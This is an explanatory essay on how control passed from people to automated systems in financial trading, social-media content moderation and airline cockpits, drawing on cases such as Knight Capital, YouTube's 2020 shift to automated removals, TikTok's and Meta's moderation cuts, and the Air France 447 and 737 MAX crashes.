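After the Flash Crash, US regulators relied mainly on automatic controls. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that are clearly wrong or would take the firm past a preset limit. The full rule was in force when Knight's router failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken several of its requirements.

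Knight's figures show why these limits have to work without a person. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, its $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second if it had blocked new orders. A manager who noticed the problem and disconnected the router within one minute would have let through about $150 million.

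A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade with algorithms to have one. It gives a person on-the-loop control. At Knight, a switch would have helped more if staff had also been told to use it whenever an account passed its limit.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused all trading in an S&P 500 share across US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In September it extended the rule to more securities. Exchanges later added price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices but let other trades continue.

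The E-Mini's five-second pause on May 6 showed that even a short halt can help. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and so led to the recovery. Software must have done much of this, since five seconds is barely enough for a person to read a screen and act, whereas a five-minute halt gives people time to think.

A dealer who stops to consider a price normally risks losing money to someone faster. During a trading halt, rivals cannot trade on that exchange, and if the halt covers all markets, they cannot trade elsewhere either. A rule that slows everyone down can therefore give people back some control that they would risk losing money to keep on their own. Because the halt is triggered automatically, nobody has to persuade competitors to stop in the middle of a crash.

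### New York without its floor

The NYSE kept some human traders after it automated. On March 23, 2020, it closed its floor because of COVID-19 and traded without them. The exchange's chief operating officer, quoted in *Trading Loses 'Color'* (Flanagan, 2020), said it was the first day without traders on the floor since 1792. The floor reopened on May 26 with fewer people.

The closure let researchers measure what the traders contributed. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared the change in NYSE shares with the change in similar shares that the closure did not affect. This separated the effect of the closure from that of the pandemic, which disrupted all share trading that month. Without floor traders, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at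 Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works.

Floor traders still added value even though algorithms handled most of the trading, and Roesch gives two explanations. People on the floor share information that electronic trading cannot convey, and customers let brokers judge when to buy and sell. Partial reopenings of the floor let the researchers test the first explanation, and they found evidence that meeting in person helps.

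The effect was modest, however, and the market kept working. *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (Lincoln Daily News) reports that the NYSE did not lose a significant share of trading while the floor was closed. The exchange also had a commercial reason to reopen the floor, which set it apart from its competitors. The traders probably kept their place more because some customers value what they do than because they wanted to stay, since LIFFE's members also wanted to stay and still lost their floor.

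### Traders who hold back

People who run trading algorithms can usually still override them, but many try not to. For *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, Borch and Lange (2017) interviewed and observed high-frequency traders and read how-to books written for them. They found that the ideal trader had become someone who doesn't interfere with their algorithms for emotional reasons, and that traders practiced techniques of self-discipline to hold back.

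These traders see the wish to step in as a weakness to overcome. A trader who stops a sound program after three losing trades may miss the gains that would have followed. If he wrote the program or chose its settings, he also carries out his own earlier decision by leaving it alone. He gives up control over the next trade to keep control over his strategy. These traders restrain themselves, unlike the operators in the plant Bainbridge described, whose managers had to stop them from switching to manual control.

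A trader who has learned to ignore discomfort may wait too long to stop a broken program. At first, its losses can look like those of a good strategy that the market has moved against. Setting a limit in advance helps, because he can decide while calm how large a loss should stop the program.

Firms also have reasons to keep people watching the algorithms. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* argues that very fast algorithms have to be "stupid", and that this stupidity and competition both limit how far firms can automate trading. On this view, people remain because the algorithms cannot understand unusual events, even though people are too slow to correct individual trades.

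### What people still decide

In 2025, Brogaard and colleagues wrote that algorithmic trading "now dominates financial markets". Algorithms make most of the decisions that take place within seconds: which price to quote, which offer to accept, and how to divide a large order. Traders who wanted to keep making these decisions themselves could not compete with faster rivals, except in some business where customers valued a person's judgment.

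People have kept more control over slower decisions. In the Flash Crash, people at the fund company decided to sell $4.1 billion of futures and chose the program that sold them. Firms choose their strategies and set their loss limits. Exchanges and regulators decide when trading must stop and which trades to cancel. A few minutes' delay in these decisions usually does little harm, or the rules make everyone wait.

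Surveys of AI in finance suggest that firms still keep people involved in many other decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. According to The Stack, 55% of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the AI made a range of decisions itself but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

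That low figure doesn't mean people make 98% of decisions in finance. The survey counted uses, so a system that makes a million decisions a day could count the same as one that makes ten. Also, many trading programs follow fixed rules and may not count as AI. Knight's router followed such rules, and it made millions of trades that nobody approved.

The figures are also getting old. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which ran the survey together, have been working on a new one, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This implies that about 58% of the firms had agents with some autonomy. But "some autonomy" could describe an agent that drafts a report by itself or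 one that moves customers' money.

AI agents could take over decisions that earlier trading programs left to people. Faster trading alone gave employers little reason to replace a fund manager who takes a week to choose an investment, because she doesn't need to react in milliseconds. They would have more reason to replace her with an agent that chose better investments, or equally good ones while costing less than she does.

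## Cost: how content moderation passed to automated systems

Traders gave up many decisions because a person could not react in time. For social media platforms, the problem with content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break the rules, is cost. A person can often tell within half a minute whether a video breaks a platform's rules, and the platform rarely loses money while they think. But users upload billions of videos, and paying people to judge them is expensive. Content moderation therefore tests whether the wish for control keeps humans in the loop when each decision costs little but the total cost is high.

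### The path of a post

A post usually appears as soon as its author uploads it, so moderators mostly decide what to take down. Software flags some posts as possible violations, and users report others. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company's software normally sends a suspicious video to a human reviewer. Reviewers find no violation in millions of these videos every quarter.

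According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, a reviewer who finds a violation records which rule the video broke. The uploader may receive a strike, and YouTube closes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Uploaders can appeal a strike or a closure.

This procedure puts a reviewer in the loop for removing a flagged video, although nobody is in the loop for publishing it. A platform can also let the software remove a video by itself, in which case a reviewer may see the video only if the uploader appeals. By then, a video about an election may no longer be useful.

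Platforms' figures can make it hard to tell whether software or a person decided to remove content. YouTube's software first flagged 93% of the videos the company removed in the second quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. A person may have confirmed the violation before a flagged video came down, so the figure doesn't show how many removals software decided on its own.

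### How many reviewers a platform would need

TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Over 884,000 Kenyan TikTok videos removed in three months over violations*. That implies about 36.8 billion uploads in three months. Automated systems detected and took down about 178 million of the removed videos, which leaves about 6 million for people.

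A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each video and works seven hours a day for 60 days a quarter can judge 120 × 7 × 60 = 50,400 videos in that time. Suppose each reviewer costs $20,000 a year.

| What people approve | Videos per quarter | Reviewers | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every upload | 36.8 billion | 730,000 | $14.6 billion |
| Every removal | 184 million | 3,650 | $73 million |
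| Only the removals that software did not make | 6 million | 120 | $2.4 million |

The real cost would be higher because borderline videos take longer to review, and reviewers also have to look at flagged videos that turn out to be harmless. If each video took two minutes and half of the flagged videos were harmless, approving every removal would take about 29,000 reviewers and cost $580 million a year.

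Platforms are unlikely to pay people to approve every upload, but a large one could afford to have people approve every removal. Google came fairly close to having enough staff to do so. In 2019 it had more than 10,000 people detecting, reviewing and removing content, according to YouTube. A platform that lets software remove posts by itself is therefore usually choosing to save money rather than keep a person in the loop.

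A platform that automates moderation may also be choosing to act sooner. More than 72% of the violating videos that YouTube's software detected in the second quarter of 2022 had fewer than ten views when they were removed. A violent video could reach far more people while it waited for a human reviewer. The platform could hide videos until someone reviewed them, but this would also hide harmless ones.

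### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, YouTube began sending its reviewers home because of COVID-19. It let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. Removing only the videos that its remaining reviewers could check would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

The table compares the last quarter before the full change with the first quarter after it. The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the violent extremism figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

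| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The share of removed videos that were later reinstated rose from 0.7% to 1.4%. The true error rate was probably higher, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. But it was probably well below 50%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The comparison is imperfect because people may have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdown.

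YouTube's executives chose to accept the most wrongful removals for violent extremism and child safety, where they thought leaving a harmful video online would be worst. To limit the damage to uploaders, they generally didn't issue strikes unless a person had reviewed the video, and they assigned extra resources to appeals. So people still made some of the decisions that mattered most to uploaders, even as software made more of the removals.

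Facebook also relied more on software, and TheWrap reports that the company removed 22.5 million posts under one of its policies. Without matching figures for wrongful removals, that number is weak evidence of how well the software worked.

By September, YouTube was bringing back more reviewers. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter. YouGov reports that he said computers didn't understand cultural context and nuance as well as people do.

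YouTube's return to human review is the clearest case in moderation of a company giving decisions back to people, but it only partly supports the idea that the wish to keep control keeps humans in the loop. YouTube's executives were able to reverse the change and did so even though human review cost more. But Mohan's reason was that people made better decisions, not that people ought to decide. A company that reasons this way will keep its reviewers only until software is as accurate as they are.

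### Changing millions of decisions from the top

Executives can control what a platform removes without looking at individual posts. Suppose software estimates the chance that each post breaks a rule, and the platform removes any post above 90%. If an executive lowers the threshold to 70%, the platform will also remove posts with an 80% chance of breaking a rule. Out of every 1,000 such posts, about 800 will break a rule and 200 will not.

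The same executive would have to retrain thousands of human reviewers to apply the new threshold. Software applies it to every post at once, so she gains control just as the bank executive does when she replaces her loan officers with a program.

YouTube removed more in 2020, but in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced steps to allow more speech. It directed its automated searches toward illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. By August, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

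Looser enforcement exposed people to more harmful content. TechRound reports that in early 2025, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook, and violent and graphic material also became slightly more common. Meta attributed part of the change to adjusting its filters to remove fewer harmless posts.

These increases are small, and executives may have thought them acceptable in exchange for fewer mistakes. They had political reasons too. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR report carried by WBHM, connects Meta's changes with Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favor with President Trump. Meta's leaders changed the outcome of a vast number of decisions without having to persuade the people who had been making them.

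The NPR report was mainly about a different kind of review, in which Meta's staff assessed whether a new feature might harm users, for example by exposing private information, before it was released. According to Fortune (2025), these assessors needed others to sign off before an update could go out, whereas AI would now evaluate the dangers itself. Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools* reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments and keep people for novel or complex cases.

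A moderator mostly carries out the company's rules, but a risk assessor can obstruct an executive. An executive who wants to launch a feature this week gains control if software clears it immediately and nobody in another department can delay it. Executives also had a competitive reason to automate. NPR describes a long-running effort to use AI to move faster against TikTok, OpenAI and Snap.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some automation could improve the company's review process, but warned that too much would lower the quality of reviews. The harm would fall partly on users, who have no say in how Meta approves its features.

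### TikTok's removals and job cuts

TikTok's figures show a sudden fall in removals made by people. The table combines the earlier figures for early 2026 with those in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and Elton's (2026) *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Other removals | Restored, as a share of removals |
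|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million | 3.9% |
| October to December 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 22.7 million | 4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 6.0 million | 4.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 188 million | more than 97% | under 5.7 million | not reported |

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, TikTok's removals without automation fell by almost three quarters, while the share of removed videos that it restored barely changed. If the software had made many more mistakes than the people it replaced, more appeals would probably have succeeded.

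But this is weak evidence that the change did no harm, because many people don't appeal and the restoration rate leaves out harmful videos that the software missed. Catching those videos was a large part of the reason for employing moderators. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what gets past the algorithm. A change in how TikTok counts removals could also explain part of the jump.

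The company has cut moderation jobs as its use of automation has grown:

- In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.
- In July 2026 it cut jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, the second year in a row that its trust and safety staff had lost jobs, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
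- In August 2026 it began offering redundancy agreements in Dublin, where it planned to create 320 posts but still employ about 300 fewer people overall, as The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports.
- The same month it announced the closure of its Nashville office, with 250 job losses that affected moderation staff, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.

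Some of this work may have gone to other people rather than to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes platforms both relying on AI and moving some of their work elsewhere. If a moderator in Dublin loses her job to a cheaper moderator in another country, a person still makes the decisions.

Some of the TikTok workers are fighting their dismissal, so they evidently wanted to keep their jobs. That is different from wanting to control what appears on TikTok, and they had little power over either. TikTok's executives appear to have regarded judging individual videos as a task that software could do more cheaply. Nothing in these cases suggests that they wanted people to do it and gave that up reluctantly.

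### Meta replaces its contractors

Meta has long paid outside companies to do much of its moderation, using thousands of contract workers, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on these contractors over the next few years. Meta (2026) promised to deploy more advanced AI systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

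The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were handling half the requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report, as retold in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says Meta had already reached the halfway point in 2025.

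People told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its huge AI investments, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the purpose was better moderation. In Meta's tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

Both explanations can be true, and both imply that a company with cheaper and more accurate AI will keep paying for human decisions only if it values them for their own sake. Meta's executives have given little sign that they value human decisions about ordinary posts in this way.

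Platforms have kept people more involved in some other decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement, and that the company's experts remain in charge of writing its policies and of designing, training and evaluating its AI. Involving people in these decisions costs less because there are far fewer of them than posts, and mistakes in them can do more damage. EU rules also do not let platforms decide users' complaints by automated means alone.

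### The case for letting software decide

Unlike most decisions people might want to keep, moderation decisions can seriously harm the person making them. Ouazar saw content involving terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. A moderator may have to watch a disturbing video to the end to determine which rule it breaks, whereas an ordinary user can scroll past it.

RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that doctors diagnosed "severe" post-traumatic stress disorder in 140 former moderators at one company. At another, some moderators became addicted to graphic content or adopted extreme views after reading misinformation and hate speech every day. In a 2020 legal settlement, Meta agreed to provide counseling. It also lets reviewers blur images or remove their color, though an Australian study questions how much this helps.

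A person can reasonably prefer that a machine look at such material, so automation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's wish for control failed. Losing the job can still leave a moderator worse off, and many moderators made the decisions from which AI learned to do the work.

Software has other advantages. Meta says that in early tests its newer systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had found. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. These are Meta's own results in areas it chose to describe, so they don't establish that the systems do as well with satire or political argument. Still, Meta is now replacing reviewers because it finds its software more precise, whereas YouTube brought reviewers back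 in 2020 because its software was less precise.

Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected these criticisms. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the Association for Progressive Communications, an internet rights network, warns that mistakes could do the most harm in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline. Users there also have little influence over a company based in California.

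### Checking the software

Meta's published error rates have not risen as AI has taken over more of the work. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

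A 9% error rate still meant at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's rate isn't directly comparable with the 4.8% of removed videos that TikTok restored, because Meta checks a sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. Its figure should therefore capture more of its mistakes.

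This check depends on people. According to Meta, they label the sampled posts, and if two disagree, a third can settle it. YouTube said in 2020 that it needed human review both to train its software and to check it. A company that removed all its reviewers would have less reliable information about whether their replacement worked.

Automated systems can also go wrong suddenly. For a very brief period in late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly flagged, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the same document, Meta says it has started using AI to help measure how much violating content people see. If similar models remove posts and estimate how many violations remain, both may miss the same violations. An executive would then see a reassuringly low estimate and have no reason to change the threshold.

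Human checking on this scale is affordable. At 30 seconds per removal, one reviewer could label a random sample of 10,000 in about 12 working days, enough to estimate a 9% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling each of 100 languages this way would take about 20 reviewers three months. Even if difficult cases took four times as long, about 80 people could measure how often the company's software wrongly removed posts in each language.

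## Convenience: what autopilots left to pilots

An airline captain is unusually well placed to keep control. US rules make the pilot in command the final authority over a flight, and she can usually switch off the autopilot. Flying by hand for ten minutes costs her airline almost nothing, so the pressures that took decisions away from traders and moderators are much weaker here. If pilots still stop using their authority, the most likely reason is that the autopilot makes their work easier.

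### What the automation does

Pilots can hand over the work of flying one part at a time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the main systems. An autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading or altitude, or to follow a route. The crew enters the route into the flight management computer before departure, as a series of points, altitudes and speeds. The computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point to the next. Pilots who turn the autopilot off can still follow a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.

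Crews normally take off by hand, switch on the autopilot during the climb, and take over again to land. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from the UN's aviation agency, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had each flown about 623 hours in the previous year. If their flights lasted eight hours, five minutes of hand flying on each of 78 flights would total 6.5 hours a year, shared between at least two pilots.

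Convenience explains only part of this. Above 29,000 feet, where controllers separate aircraft by as little as 1,000 feet of altitude, crews normally have to let the autopilot hold their height. Pilots still make many decisions, such as whether to fly around a storm or abandon a landing. They are in the loop for the route, which they enter and approve, and on the loop for the movements of the controls.

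But pilots also leave the automation on when they could turn it off. According to Casner and colleagues, many airlines let pilots switch systems off for practice. Of the 16 pilots in their study, 11 said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot while following the flight director. Only two ever turned off both the autopilot and the flight director, and none practiced navigating without the computer.

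### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing, the two main makers of airliners, disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Airbus's limits as "hard" and Boeing's as "soft". Airbus's computers block commands that would break the aircraft or cause a loss of control, while a Boeing pilot who insists can go past the limits.

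A pilot who holds an Airbus A320's control stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. In a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can keep rolling.

The case for soft limits is that engineers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines crew lost control of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific and pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice what the manufacturer had designed the aircraft for. The maneuver damaged the tail, but everyone survived. Hard limits might have stopped the crew from pulling so hard, but they might also have prevented the dive.

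With hard limits, engineers make the final decision on a few extreme maneuvers years before the flight. Pilots lose little that they would want to use, since hardly any ever need to roll an airliner past 67 degrees. Kahn and colleagues note that both companies' aircraft have very good safety records, so neither approach is clearly better.

Airbus's limits also depend on working sensors. If the computers lose reliable speed readings, some of the protection disappears and the pilot regains final authority during an emergency.

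### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues tested what pilots can still do when the automation is off. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different combinations of systems. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something else.

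The pilots could still handle the aircraft. With the autopilot and flight director off, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities during the arrival. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. The table shows how they did when they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of the flight management computer.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
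|---|---:|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. Most could still operate the old equipment, but they failed to look at the chart, work out their position and plan the next step, tasks the computer normally does for them.

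The experimenters also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When an altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked the other altimeters.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. This supports Bainbridge's argument that monitoring a machine erodes the skills needed to take over from it, and suggests that pilots who follow what the computer is doing lose less skill. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, so it cannot show how much skill these 16 pilots had lost to automation. The copilot was also told not to point out mistakes,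 which a real copilot would do.

Other research is less reassuring about pilots' handling skills. In *Flying the Needles: Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

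Pilots may not notice that their flying skills are declining. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots, about 75% of whom said they often practiced basic instrument flying. In a simulator, the pilots' average grades on five basic maneuvers were significantly below the US standard for airline pilots. A pilot who wants to remain able to take over, and believes she still can, has little reason to turn the autopilot off more often.

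### Following a wrong prompt

A pilot can also have the skill to decide and still do what the machine suggests. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this tendency, called automation bias, in simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centered, watched gauges and marked points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when to respond. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

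| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last entry for wrong prompts is derived from the totals. Students with the aid did better overall, but they followed almost two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds.

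Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. By these figures, if people relied on such an aid just as much when it failed more often, it would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate counts every event equally, however. An aid that helps with routine tasks but fails on engine fires could do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

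Airline pilots made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Afterward, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

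These pilots had the authority and information to reject the warning, and a sound rule for when to do so. They may have acted as they did because waiting seems too dangerous when an engine may be on fire, which would be reasonable if false alarms were rare. But they didn't describe their policy that way.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested possible remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. A second person made no difference to either kind of mistake. This casts some doubt on the rule that airliners carry two pilots, although the second student also had arithmetic to do. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help significantly, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each one. Students who had automation bias explained to them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training,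 but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Air France 447: a sudden return of control

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched off, and so did the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling (flying at too steep an angle for the wings to hold the aircraft up). The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

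The pilots had complete control of the aircraft and could have recovered by lowering the nose, but they didn't understand what was happening. Kahn and colleagues blame both human error and a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to recognize. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

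The official French report, as quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed the "absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes. The autopilot normally flies at that height, so the crew had almost no chance to learn on the job either.

Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar failure, in which every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Of the 16 pilots, 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Nearly all eventually diagnosed the problem. Many experienced pilots would therefore probably make the same first mistake as the Air France crew if control returned to them without warning.

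### Asiana 214: a misunderstood mode

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The plane was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this put the autothrottle on hold, so it no longer controlled the plane's speed, although the pilot thought it did.

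The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed. The crew tried to abandon the landing when they were less than 100 feet up, and the tail struck a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot had used his final authority to override the automation, but the override had an effect he didn't know about. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also criticized the complexity of the automation, how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it, and Asiana's policy of encouraging pilots to use as much automation as possible. Because of that policy, Asiana's pilots weren't entirely free to choose how often they flew by hand.

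Casner and colleagues' results suggest that other pilots make the same mistake. During aborted landings, pilots who steered by hand but left the autothrottle on missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than ten knots. When the same pilots also controlled the thrust, they missed only two of 32. Sharing a task with a machine can be harder than doing all of it, because the pilot has to know which part the machine is doing.

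### The Boeing 737 MAX: automation the pilots didn't know about

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself, based on readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

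Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, so they had final authority, as Boeing's philosophy requires. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this violated the company's own principle of designing for what pilots already know from training and experience. They also cite the NTSB's finding that the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

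Money was part of the reason. In 2020, a US House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Regulators might have required that training if Boeing had described MCAS as a major new function. Boeing and its customers benefited from treating the change as small, while the pilots who had to overrule the software had no say.

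The software was hard to overrule even for pilots who knew about it. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the backup wheel by hand.

### The safety record

These accidents happened while flying was becoming far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about one chance in 350,000 of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, the chance was about one in 13.7 million, or 39 times lower.

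Automation has helped make flying safer. ICAO calls it "undeniable" that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, and cites Airbus figures comparing generations of aircraft from 1958 to 2022. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from autopilots, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and crew training also improved over that period.

Still, passengers have good reason to prefer a modern cockpit, even if its pilots have lost some of their skill. So do the pilots, who are on the same aircraft. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on may be choosing sensibly, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who defers to a well-informed subordinate. The accidents show that this choice becomes dangerous when the machine stops working or does something she doesn't expect.

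### Bringing back hand flying

Regulators want pilots to benefit from automation without losing the ability to fly by hand. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, SAFO 17007, which recommends that airlines encourage hand flying in training and on ordinary flights. In 2022 the agency issued broader guidance on how crews should manage an aircraft's flight path.

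A recommendation leaves the decision to the airline. The FAA later drew up a survey to ask 324 operators what they had done in response to the alert, so it evidently couldn't assume they had done much. An airline has some reason not to follow the recommendation, because a pilot who practices with passengers on board may fly less smoothly than the autopilot or make a mistake it would not.

The problem persisted after the alert, and ICAO repeated the warning in 2024. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports on an international survey presented in 2025. The survey's organizers proposed clear airline policies that support hand flying and planned to discuss next steps in 2026. According to Flying Magazine's *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*, the Air Line Pilots Association also wants its members to fly by hand regularly throughout their careers.

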